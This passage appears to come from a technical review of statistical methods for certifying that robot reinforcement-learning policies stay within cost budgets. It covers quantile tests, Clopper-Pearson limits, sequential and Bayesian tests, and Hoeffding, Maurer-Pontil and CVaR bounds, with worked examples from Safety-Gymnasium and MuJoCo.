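### Counting episodes over budget

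Let $p = P(C > d)$ be a policy's true exceedance probability, and let ε be the largest value that the criterion permits. For the median, ε is 50%, and for the 95% quantile it is 5%. The tester runs $n$ episodes and counts the number $K$ that cost more than the budget. If the episodes are independent and conditions stay the same, $K$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

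The only unknown in this formula is $p$. An episode that costs 26 adds one to the count, and so does one that costs a billion, so the tester needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the largest possible cost. The robot's complexity doesn't matter either, because each episode yields only a yes or a no. Bounds on the mean and CVaR do need some such assumption, because a rare enough and large enough cost can raise either of them by any amount without appearing in the test (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*).

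The simplest test passes a policy only if none of the $n$ episodes goes over budget, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. If the policy fails the criterion, $p$ is greater than ε, so this probability is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep the false-acceptance rate at or below δ, the tester chooses $n$ so that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

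At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the formula gives 58.4 for the 95% quantile, so the test needs 59 episodes. The table shows how many episodes are needed for other quantiles, and for tests that allow one or two episodes over budget, at the same confidence level.

| Criterion | Permitted share over budget | Episodes if none may fail | Episodes if one may fail | Episodes if two may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
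| Median | 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 90% quantile | 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% quantile | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% quantile | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

When ε, the permitted share of episodes over budget, is small, the zero-failure test needs about $3/\varepsilon$ episodes, so halving ε roughly doubles the number required. The median test needs only five episodes because up to half of all episodes may exceed the budget. Policy B, whose cost is four times the budget in 10% of episodes, passes the five-episode test 59% of the time. Passing is the correct result, since its median cost is 0.

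### When some episodes go over budget

For tests with failures, Clopper and Pearson published an exact method in 1934. After $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the upper limit on $p$ is the largest value that would still give $k$ or fewer failures with probability at least δ:

$$\bar p = \max\Big\{p' : \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p'^{\,i} (1-p')^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

The policy passes if $\bar p \le \varepsilon$. Vincent and colleagues prove that $\bar p$ is below the true $p$ with probability at most δ, so the test's false-acceptance rate is at most δ.

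If one of 59 episodes goes over budget, the policy hasn't met the 95% quantile criterion with 95% confidence, because the upper confidence limit on the share of episodes over budget is 7.8%. A tester who compared only the observed share, 1.7%, with the allowed 5% would pass the policy without the required confidence. One failure in 93 episodes gives an upper limit just under 5%.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *CORE-RL* to policies they had trained in Safety-Gymnasium. They counted an episode as a failure if its cost exceeded 100 or the robot didn't complete its task, and they passed a policy if the upper limit on its failure probability was at most 5%. They ran 10,000 episodes in each of nine noise settings and used a smaller δ for each setting, so that they could be 90% confident that all nine limits held.

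On the Goal task without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 2.87% of episodes and had an upper limit of 3.28%, so it passed. On the version with a car-like robot, a policy from the same algorithm failed in 4.60% of episodes and had an upper limit of 5.10%, so it did not pass. If the tester had cared only about the setting without noise, δ could have been 10% for that setting alone. The limit for the car-like robot's policy would then have been about 4.9%, and it would have passed.

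The budget had a much larger effect. Across nine settings with little or no disturbance, the upper limit on the passing policy's chance of exceeding the budget averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100 but 47.5% with a budget of 25. The policy's mean cost was 29, although its training was meant to keep the mean below 25. With the lower budget, it would therefore typically pass on the median but fail on the mean and the 95% quantile.

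### Quantile level and confidence level

The two percentages in a "95/95" certificate, the confidence and the quantile, are easy to confuse. Suppose a company has shown with 95% confidence that a robot's 90% quantile is within budget, and a customer asks for a safer robot. The company runs 66 episodes without a failure and raises the confidence to 99.9%. The new certificate is more reliable, but it still allows up to one episode in ten to go over budget. To lower that limit to one in 100, the company has to certify the 99% quantile, which takes 230 episodes without a failure even at 90% confidence.

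The confidence level is also not the probability that a certified policy is safe. Suppose a laboratory gives 100 policies the 59-episode test. Ninety go over budget in 6% of episodes, and the other ten in 1%. On average, 2.3 of the bad policies and 5.5 of the good ones pass, so about 30% of the certificates are wrong, even though each bad policy had less than a 5% chance of passing. Haroon and Fleming make the same point about their certificate for training data. Their δ limits the probability of certifying a bad selection, but the share of certificates that are wrong can exceed δ where certification is rare.

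### How often good policies pass

A test can have a low false-acceptance rate and still reject most good policies. A test's power is the probability that it passes a policy that meets the criterion. A policy with a true exceedance probability of 1% has a fifth of the 5% that the 95% quantile criterion allows, but it passes the 59-episode test with probability $0.99^{59}$, or 55%.

Allowing some failures and running more episodes increases the power. Each test in the table keeps δ at 5% for the 95% quantile.

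| Episodes | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 2% | Passes if true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 63% | 32% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% | 37% |

A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has a 55% chance of passing with 59 episodes and a 96% chance with 181. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% would need about 830 episodes for a 90% chance. GS and colleagues show the same effect using observed failures. At 90% confidence, a tester can certify the 95% quantile after 5 failures in 184 episodes (2.7%), but needs 2,275 episodes if 4.4% of them fail.

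Running more episodes without allowing more failures makes the test harder to pass. With 92 episodes, one short of the number that permits a failure, the 1% policy passes only 40% of the time. The false-acceptance rate also drops to 0.9%, so the test is much stricter than the tester intended. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that this kind of method is conservative because counts are whole numbers. A tester should therefore choose a number of episodes at which the permitted number of failures has just increased, such as 93.

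Vincent and colleagues checked the power calculation on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's body had to stay between two heights in at least 70% of episodes. Each test used ten episodes, with δ set to 20%. They generated 20 policies by choosing actions at random and ran the test 1,000 times on each. The share of tests each policy passed was close to what the binomial formula predicted, and no policy that fell short of the 70% requirement passed more than 20% of its tests.

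### Ranking the costs instead

A tester can also bound a quantile without setting a budget, by ranking the costs from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)} \le \dots \le C_{(n)}$. These ranked values are called order statistics. For the quantile at level τ, Vincent and colleagues use $C_{(k)}$ as the upper bound, where $k$ is the smallest rank for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} \tau^i (1-\tau)^{n-i} \ge 1-\delta.$$

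This bound is too low only if at least $k$ episodes cost less than the true quantile. By the definition of a quantile, each episode has probability at most τ of costing less than that. The probability that at least $k$ episodes do is therefore at most the sum of the binomial terms from $k$ upward, which is at most δ.

With 59 episodes, the highest cost is the 95% confidence upper bound on the 95% quantile. With 93 episodes, the bound is the second-highest cost, and with 124 it is the third-highest. Tetteh and Fleming used 100 episodes. With that many, the bound is the second-highest cost for the 95% quantile, the fifth-highest for the 90% quantile and the 42nd-highest for the median. A bound on the 99% quantile needs at least 299 episodes.

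Ranking and counting always give the same verdict, because $C_{(k)}$ is within budget exactly when at most $n-k$ episodes are over budget. Ranking has the advantage that the tester can compare $C_{(k)}$ with any budget, even one chosen after the test. The tester still has to fix the quantile, the confidence level and the number of episodes beforehand.

Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit, a value that, with a stated confidence, a stated share of the population doesn't exceed. Samuel Wilks worked out the theory in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017), Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced Wilks's formula to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. The nuclear industry commonly uses 59 runs of a computer model to obtain a 95/95 limit.

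The highest of 59 results tends to be well above the true 95% quantile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that it was 41% too high on average for normally distributed data. The fourth highest of 153 results was only 21% too high and varied less from one test to the next, so they recommended 153 runs for a reactor safety code.

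Conformal prediction, a method for setting limits on new observations, uses the same ranks but usually gives a weaker guarantee. If all episodes come from the same distribution, the next one has at most a 1 in $n+1$ chance of having a higher cost than all $n$ earlier ones. With 19 earlier episodes, the next one therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within their highest cost.

That probability is an average over all the tests the tester might have run. After an unlucky test of 19 episodes, far more than 5% of later episodes can exceed the limit. The chance that the limit is at or above the policy's 95% quantile can be as low as $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 episodes. Vincent and colleagues adapted their proof from a version of conformal prediction that gives this stronger guarantee.

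### Costs above the limit and future episodes

Like any quantile limit, the certificate does not depend on how much the episodes over budget cost. The tester has a record of each of those episodes, though, and should examine it before releasing the policy.

The certificate also does not guarantee that any particular episode will stay within budget. If 5% of episodes go over, the chance of at least one overrun in the next 20 episodes is 64%, and a robot that runs 400 episodes a day will average 20 overruns a day.

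Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise the 95/95 method because repeating the search often gives a higher limit. The highest cost in a second set of 59 episodes will exceed the highest in the first about half of the time, ignoring ties. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the 95% quantile, but it shows that later episodes can have higher costs than any in the test.

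Tests can easily miss failures that are rarer than the criterion permits. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes an imaginary device with 2,500 cells, a few of which exceed a safety limit. In 45 of 100 samples of 90 cells each, no cell exceeded the limit. A violation rate of about 0.9% would produce this result. A 95/95 certificate would be correct for this device, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that no cell exceeds the limit.

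### Stopping early or carrying on

If a policy fails once in a 59-episode test, the tester may want to run another 34 episodes and apply the 93-episode rule, then perhaps another 31 and apply the 124-episode rule. Each rule has a false-acceptance rate of at most 5%, but using them one after another gives a bad policy three chances to pass. A policy whose true exceedance probability is just over 5% has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three stages.

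GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only when early results look promising, but the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit does not account for this. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) note that a tester of AI agents who chooses the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing results has to calibrate the combined rule separately.

One solution is to plan the stages in advance and divide δ between them. For example, the tester can pass a policy after 72 episodes with no failures or after 110 with at most one. Each stage has a false-acceptance rate below 2.5%, so the total is below 5%.

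Another solution allows the tester to check after every episode. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by $0.99/0.95$ after each episode within budget and by $0.01/0.05$ after each episode over budget, and passes the policy if the score reaches 20. For a policy with an exceedance probability of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1,$$

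and for a worse policy it is below 1. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the probability that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20.

With this score, a policy passes after 73 episodes if it has no failures, after 113 with one and after 153 with two. These are about a quarter more episodes than the fixed tests need for the same number of failures. But a policy with a true failure rate of 1% will eventually pass, after an average of about 122 episodes, whereas a fixed test of 124 episodes rejects it 13% of the time. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% may never pass, so the tester should also decide when to give up. Giving up early cannot raise the false-acceptance rate.

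*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a score of this kind to certify the reliability of AI agents. A team can check the score after every mission and stop at any time. Later failures do not cancel a certificate. In a test of the software, a process that had passed kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. The guarantee limits the probability that a bad process ever passes, so a team still has to watch for signs that conditions have changed.

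### A Bayesian test

The Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it after each episode. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) tested an agent that had to follow a randomly moving particle without getting too close. They required 98% confidence that at least 85% of episodes would stay within a small number of collisions.

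They treated all success rates as equally likely at the start. After $s$ successes and $v$ violations, the success rate has a Beta$(s+1, v+1)$ distribution. The test passes the policy when the probability that its success rate is 85% or more is at least 98%, and fails it when that probability is 2% or less. They ran the test after every 1,000 training episodes, using up to 1,000 test episodes each time. Confidence in the policies rose during training, but the method could still produce policies that broke the requirement.

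A policy with no violations passes after 24 episodes, compared with 25 under the zero-failure rule. With this prior, the Bayesian calculation always needs one episode fewer than Clopper–Pearson, so a 95/95 certificate would take 58 episodes instead of 59.

The 98%, however, is an average across policies, and it is correct if their failure rates really are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It does not limit the false-acceptance rate for each policy to 2%, especially as the tester checks after every episode. A policy that violates the requirement in just over 15% of episodes has about a 4% chance of passing within the first 47 episodes, and that chance grows as the test continues. A tester who wants a 2% limit for every policy can use a running score like the one above and pass the policy only when the score reaches 50.

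## What can test episodes prove about the mean and the worst-case average?

A bound on the mean or on CVaR (the worst-case average) has to allow for costs the tester hasn't seen, unlike a bound on a quantile. One episode in a thousand can double the mean if its cost is high enough, and a test of a few hundred episodes will probably not include such an episode.

### Why the tester needs a maximum cost

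Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no test of the mean is useful if costs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a robot never incurs any cost, and a tester wants a rule that will pass it after 10,000 episodes. A second robot costs nothing except in one episode in a million, which costs 100 million. Its mean cost is 100, four times the budget of 25, but there is a 99% chance that all of its 10,000 test episodes cost 0. Any rule that passes the first robot will therefore pass the second 99% of the time.

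Running more episodes can't prove that a policy's mean cost is acceptable, because a failure could be rarer still and cost even more. If a rule passes policies whose mean cost is too high at most 5% of the time, whatever their costs, it can pass a perfect policy at most 5% of the time. The same is true of a rule for CVaR, which is never below the mean. Romano and Wolf (2000) conclude in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* that a confidence interval for the mean needs some restriction on the possible distributions.

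The usual restriction is a maximum cost, $M$, which the tester must know before the test. In the Goal task, $M$ is 1,000. For any cost that adds up over steps, Vincent and colleagues recommend setting $M$ to the highest possible cost of one step times the number of steps. If a step's cost has no natural limit, the tester can cap it, but the certificate then covers only the capped cost.

### Why the textbook interval fails

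The standard 95% upper limit on a mean is the average of the test costs plus $1.645\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of episodes. This formula relies on the average being normally distributed, which is approximately true for large $n$, but how large $n$ has to be depends on the policy.

Policy C costs 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1%. In 37% of tests with 100 episodes, every episode costs 0. The average, the standard deviation, the upper limit and the estimated CVaR at 10% are then all 0, so the policy passes a CVaR limit of 25 although its true CVaR is 100.

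A test of the mean can accept bad policies more often than intended. Suppose a robot's cost is 20 in 99.4% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 0.6%, when it gets stuck in a hazard. Its mean cost is 25.9, so it should fail. But in 55% of tests with 100 episodes, every episode has a cost of 20. The textbook upper confidence limit on the mean is then also 20, so the robot passes. The test therefore wrongly accepts this robot at least 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

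Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results, has the same problem, because resampling 100 identical costs only produces that cost again. Both methods work well once a test contains many catastrophes, and policy C would have about 100 in 10,000 episodes.

### Three bounds on the mean

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known alternative in 1963. If costs lie between 0 and $M$ and the episodes are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

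$$E[C] \le \bar C + gM, \qquad g = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average test cost. At 95% confidence, $g$ is about $1.22/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 episodes add 122 to the average when $M$ is 1,000.

The bound is more useful for quantities with a small range. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a neural network that proposes control actions for simulated robots and vehicles. A filter checks each proposal and uses a safe backup plan if the proposal fails. One of the paper's bounds is on the expected share of proposals that pass. A share lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 episodes would give a margin of 3.9 percentage points. For the Goal task, the same $g$ means a margin of 39, which is more than the budget.

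Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a bound in 2009 that also uses the sample variance $s^2$ of the test costs:

$$E[C] \le \bar C + \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The middle term is small if the costs vary little. The last term covers the risk that the test has missed rare, high costs and so underestimated the variance. It still depends on $M$, but it shrinks as $1/n$, whereas Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

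T. W. Anderson's bound, from 1969, starts with the whole distribution. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test episodes that cost at most $x$ exceeds the true share by no more than $g$, for every $x$ at once. This holds for δ up to one half. In the worst case consistent with that limit, a share $g$ of episodes that looked cheap in the test really belongs at the maximum cost. The tester therefore removes the cheapest share $g$ of the test episodes and replaces them with episodes that cost $M$:

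$$E[C] \le gM + (1-g)\,W_{1-g},$$

where $W_s$ is the average cost of the most expensive share $s$ of the test episodes.

The result is never worse than Hoeffding's bound, because the replaced episodes have costs of at least 0. It equals Hoeffding's bound if those costs are all exactly 0, as they often are for policies that rarely touch a hazard.

### Bounds on CVaR

The same replacement gives a bound on CVaR. The tester again moves a share $g$ of episodes to the maximum cost, then averages the worst share α of the altered distribution:

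$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{g}{\alpha}M + \Big(1-\frac{g}{\alpha}\Big)W_{\alpha-g}.$$

Thomas and Learned-Miller derived this bound in a more complicated form in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019), and Vincent and colleagues simplified it. Setting α to 1 gives Anderson's bound on the mean.

Dividing by α makes the bound on CVaR much looser than the bound on the mean. With 3,745 episodes at 95% confidence, $g$ is 2%, so the bound on the mean is computed as if 2% of all episodes had the maximum cost. For CVaR at 10%, that 2% is a fifth of the tail, so the bound is at least 200 in the Goal task even if every test episode costs 0. With fewer than 150 episodes, $g$ is larger than the tail and the bound is 1,000, the maximum cost.

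An earlier bound comes from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. It adds a margin to the average cost of the worst share α of the test episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le W_\alpha + M\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

The margin of Brown's bound grows with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ as the tail gets smaller, whereas the margin of the newer bound can grow with $1/\alpha$. At 95% confidence, Brown's margin is $14.3M/\sqrt{n}$ for the worst 10% of episodes, and the newer bound's is at most $12.2M/\sqrt{n}$. For the worst 1%, Brown's is $45M/\sqrt{n}$, and the newer bound's can reach $122M/\sqrt{n}$. In their own experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their newer upper bound significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases.

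Brown's bound also assumes a continuous distribution, which whole-number costs don't have. A tester could satisfy this assumption by adding a tiny random amount to each cost.

The upper bound in the 2019 paper requires a known maximum cost but not a known minimum. The paper originally stated that the bound did not depend on the maximum, but by Bahadur and Savage's argument, every valid upper bound requires one. Thomas (2020) corrected the statement in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after Joseph Vincent pointed out the error.

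*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) generalise the method by bounding the CVaR of one distribution using another that differs from it by a limited amount. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is the special case in which the second distribution is the test data with the worst-case correction. The general version also works with samples from an imperfect simulator, if the tester can bound how much the simulator differs from reality.

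### A test in which every episode costs nothing

The best possible test result shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose every test episode in the Goal task costs 0, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the mean cost, or the CVaR at 10%, is at most 25.

The tester can also count the episodes with non-zero cost. If $p$ is the true probability of a non-zero cost, the mean is at most $pM$ and CVaR at 10% is at most $pM/0.1$. The mean is within budget if $p$ is at most 2.5%, and the CVaR if $p$ is at most 0.25%. The zero-failure test for quantiles then gives the number of episodes needed to show that $p$ is within either limit.

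The table's Maurer–Pontil bound on CVaR relies on the fact that a mean of at most 2.5 guarantees a 10% CVaR of at most 25.

| Method | Episodes to certify the mean | Episodes to certify CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2,397 | 239,659 |
| Anderson; Thomas and Learned-Miller | 2,397 | 239,659 |
| Brown | — | 327,548 |
| Maurer–Pontil | 346 | 3,444 |
| Counting non-zero episodes | 119 | 1,197 |

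Hoeffding's bound needs the most episodes for the mean because it allows for the most variable cost possible, 0 in half of episodes and 1,000 in the other half, which has a standard deviation of 500. But the cost of a policy with a mean of 25 has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{25 \times 975}$, or about 156. The Maurer–Pontil bound uses the variance measured in the test, which is low, so only the bound's last term remains.

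The gap is much wider for CVaR, because the estimate must be ten times as precise. Hoeffding's margin shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten times the precision takes 100 times as many episodes. The other two methods need only about ten times as many.

The uniform bound on the distribution, which Thomas and Learned-Miller use, is inefficient here for a related reason. It allows the same error $g$ everywhere, so $g$ has to be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed share of episodes fluctuates most. Shares near 0% or 100% fluctuate far less. If a policy has a non-zero cost in 0.25% of episodes, there is only a 5% chance that all 1,197 episodes in a test will have zero cost. Ruling out the same policy with the uniform bound takes 200 times as many episodes.

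No valid method can lower the required counts of 119 clean episodes for the mean and 1,197 for CVaR. A policy that costs 1,000 in just over 2.5% of episodes fails the mean criterion, but its first 118 episodes will all cost 0 about 5.04% of the time. A rule that always passes a clean test of 118 episodes would therefore have a false-acceptance rate above 5%. The same reasoning applies to CVaR.

Haroon and Fleming first used 100 episodes for each policy. That is too few to certify a mean of 25 with 95% confidence, even if every episode costs 0, because the lowest valid upper limit on the mean would be 29.5. For CVaR at 10%, the limit would be 295. A tester would need 59 clean episodes to certify the 95% quantile and 11,982 to certify CVaR at 1%.

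The maximum cost affects these numbers as much as the budget does. If episodes could last twice as long, making $M$ 2,000, certifying the mean would take 239 clean episodes by counting or 9,587 by Hoeffding's bound.

### When some episodes have a cost

Counting treats every non-zero episode as if it had the maximum cost. It works so well in the all-zero case partly because there are no non-zero episodes to overstate. If a robot clips a hazard for one step in every episode, its true mean cost is 1, but counting gives an upper limit of 1,000.

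A tester can reduce this problem by choosing a cutoff $t$ before the test and counting only the episodes that cost more than $t$. If their true share is $p$, then

$$E[C] \le t + (M-t)\,p, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha \le t + \frac{(M-t)\,p}{\alpha}.$$

The next table shows roughly how many episodes each method needs to certify a mean of at most 25 at 95% confidence. The counts hold if the test costs match the policy's true distribution exactly.

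| Policy | True mean | Hoeffding | Anderson | Maurer–Pontil | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 always | 20 | 59,915 | 57,543 | 1,723 | 586 (cutoff of 20) |
| B: 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 10 | 6,660 | 6,660 | 720 | impossible |
| C: 0 in 99%, 1,000 in 1% | 10 | 6,660 | 6,660 | 1,200 | 400 (cutoff of 0) |

Policy A never goes over budget, but it takes more episodes to certify than C by every method in the table. A's mean cost is only 5 below the budget, so the tester has to rule out very rare catastrophes that would push the mean over budget. Certifying that A's CVaR at 10% is at most 25 takes even more episodes, 5,871 by counting and about 5.8 million by the uniform bound.

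Counting with a single cutoff can't certify policy B. With a cutoff of 0, the tester has to treat the 10% of episodes that cost 100 as if they cost 1,000, which gives a limit of at least 100. With a cutoff of 100 or more, the cutoff alone brings the limit to at least 100. The Maurer–Pontil bound uses the actual sizes of the costs, so it can easily certify B.

The tester has to choose the method and the cutoff in advance, perhaps using a few pilot episodes that don't count toward the test. Calculating every bound and reporting the lowest would raise the false-acceptance rate, unless the tester divides δ between the methods, as in a test with planned stages.

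### From a bound to an acceptance test

Vincent and colleagues turn each of their bounds into a test that a policy passes if the upper bound is at most the budget. As with quantiles, a policy whose true value exceeds the budget can pass only if the bound falls below that value, so the false-acceptance rate is at most δ.

They also advise collecting new episodes to bound a policy's performance after it passes on safety, so that the two assessments stay separate.

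They checked the bounds on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For the mean they used the same four-legged robot as in their test of statistical power, and for CVaR they used Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot. They estimated each true value from 10,000 episodes, then calculated each bound 1,000 times, using a fresh set of 100 episodes each time. They set δ to 20% and used the worst 30% of episodes for CVaR. Every type of bound was at or above the true value in at least 80% of the tests, as the theory requires.

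The bounds on the mean and CVaR were noticeably looser than those on quantiles and failure probability. With 100 episodes and δ at 20%, $g$ is 9%, so the bound on the mean treats 9% of episodes as if they had the maximum cost, and the bound on CVaR does the same to 30% of the tail. Both bounds were still tighter than the alternatives that Vincent and colleagues tried. The team proved that no lower-ranked cost would give a valid bound on a quantile, but only these experiments support their choice of bounds for the mean and CVaR.

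The experiments also tested fairly easy cases. Each episode lasted about 20 steps, the robot followed a fixed sequence of actions, and only its starting state was random. The cost was the negative of the usual reward, with limits on its range, and did not measure safety. The guarantee still holds for any distribution within the known range, but the experiments don't show how many episodes it would take to test a policy with rare catastrophes.

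### A mean-cost certificate for 75 policies

Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 extra episodes for each of their 75 filter-trained policies, which gives a more realistic idea of the effort required. They applied the Maurer–Pontil bound to each policy's costs, with δ at 10%. They set the maximum cost to 1,000 in advance because using the highest observed cost would have made the bound invalid.

For each task, the table shows the mean cost over all five policies and the highest of their upper bounds. A task counts as certified only if all five bounds are within budget.

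| Task | Budget | Mean cost | Highest upper bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2.3 | 12.2 | yes |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1.1 | 8.4 | yes |
| Ant | 20 | 1.5 | 5.8 | yes |
| Hopper | 20 | 3.9 | 13.1 | yes |
| Swimmer | 20 | 59.7 | 221.3 | no |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 8.1 | 12.9 | yes |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 17.3 | 24.1 | yes |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 9.4 | 16.2 | yes |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 18.5 | 24.0 | yes |
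| PointButton1 | 25 | 13.6 | 21.3 | yes |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 28.9 | 39.4 | no |
| CarButton1 | 25 | 14.8 | 22.3 | yes |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | no |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 21.0 | 65.8 | no |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 89.0 | 130.8 | no |

Ten tasks are certified. Three of the others have a mean cost over budget. CarButton2 and PointCircle1 have a mean cost within budget but still fail, for different reasons.

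On CarButton2, all five policies have an estimated mean within budget, but the highest bound exceeds it by 1.1. Another 2,000 episodes with similar costs would have been enough to pass, because they would have cut the last term of the bound from 3.5 to 1.7. PointCircle1 fails because of the two policies described earlier, whose mean costs are over 25. More episodes would only confirm that those two should fail.

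No policy could have passed with only 100 test episodes, because the last term alone would have been 71. Hoeffding's bound would not have certified any of the fifteen tasks even with 2,000 episodes, where it adds 24 to the average cost.

The larger test gave the same fifteen verdicts on whether average cost was within budget as the earlier test, which used 100 episodes per policy. For these tasks, the earlier estimates were good enough to reach the right verdicts, but the extra episodes were needed to prove them.

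Haroon and Fleming also checked whether they could have spotted bad policies without running them. Three properties of the training data, including its size and its share of unsafe recordings, were related to a policy's cost, but each explained only about a tenth of the variation. A tester therefore has to run every policy that might be released.

The 10% error rate applies to each of the 75 bounds separately. A tester who wanted 90% confidence that all five policies for a task were within budget could set δ to 2% for each. At least two of the ten tasks, CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, would then lose certification.

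Testers can also learn little about the tail from these certificates. Applying the same method to CVaR at 10% multiplies the last term by ten, to 35, which exceeds the budget before the tester adds any observed cost. Even a policy with zero cost in 2,000 episodes would fail, although it would pass by counting.

### Costs with no known maximum

Some costs, such as repair bills, have no obvious maximum. The tester can then make an assumption about how quickly high costs become rare. The most convenient one is that costs are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. The upper bound on the mean is then $\bar C + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. Any cost between 0 and $M$ satisfies the assumption with $\sigma = M/2$, which gives Hoeffding's bound again.

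A smaller σ reduces the number of episodes needed. If σ is 50, a tester needs only 24 episodes, all with zero cost, to certify a mean of 25 with 95% confidence. But for a policy with a mean near the budget, assuming a σ of 50 means that the probability of an episode costing 1,000 is below one in $10^{80}$, so the tester has in effect assumed that catastrophes don't happen. Policy C has a standard deviation of 99, but it satisfies the assumption only if σ is at least 327. No test can confirm the right value of σ, for the same reason that no test can work without a limit on costs.

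*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives bounds on CVaR for sub-Gaussian costs and for sub-exponential costs, whose tail probabilities fall more slowly. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavy-tailed costs, for which very high values are much more likely. For these, it assumes only a limit on a moment of the cost, such as the mean of its square, and estimates CVaR after truncating the highest costs.

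For the mean, suppose the tester knows that $E[C^2]$ is at most 10,000. Costs above 1,000 can add at most $10{,}000/1{,}000 = 10$ to the mean, however large they are. The tester then only has to show that costs up to 1,000 add no more than 15, which takes 199 episodes that all have zero cost. Assuming a limit on $E[C^2]$ is much weaker than assuming a maximum cost, but the limit has to come from outside the test, perhaps from long records of similar machines.

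Another option is to replace CVaR with a measure that is easier to check. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) study one such measure, the expectile, in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*. The ν-expectile is the number $k$ that minimises the average of $(C-k)^2$, with weight ν on costs above $k$ and $1-\nu$ on costs at or below it. At ν = 0.5 it is the mean, and at higher values of ν it moves towards the highest costs. Patel and colleagues note that expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that also have a suitable penalty for comparing forecasts, which CVaR lacks.

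For sub-Gaussian costs, they bound the probability that an estimate from $n$ episodes is wrong by more than a chosen amount $e$:

$$P\big(|\hat\xi_\nu - \xi_\nu| \ge e\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\,e^2}{8\,\sigma^2\,r^2}\right),$$

where $\xi_\nu$ is the true expectile, $\hat\xi_\nu$ is the estimate and $r$ is the larger of ν and $1-\nu$ divided by the smaller. At ν = 0.9, $r$ is 9, so this bound requires 81 times as many episodes as it does for the mean. If the costs have only a finite variance, Patel and colleagues can still limit the average squared error of the estimate, but the tester again needs to know how large that variance might be.

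## What can make a valid certificate misleading?

A certificate's error rate, δ, is guaranteed only if the tester chose one policy in advance, tested it once on independent episodes and will use it under the same conditions. Otherwise, the true error rate can be much higher. Readers can also misunderstand a correct certificate by applying it to the wrong policy, or by mistaking δ for the probability that the certificate is wrong.

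### Choosing among several policies

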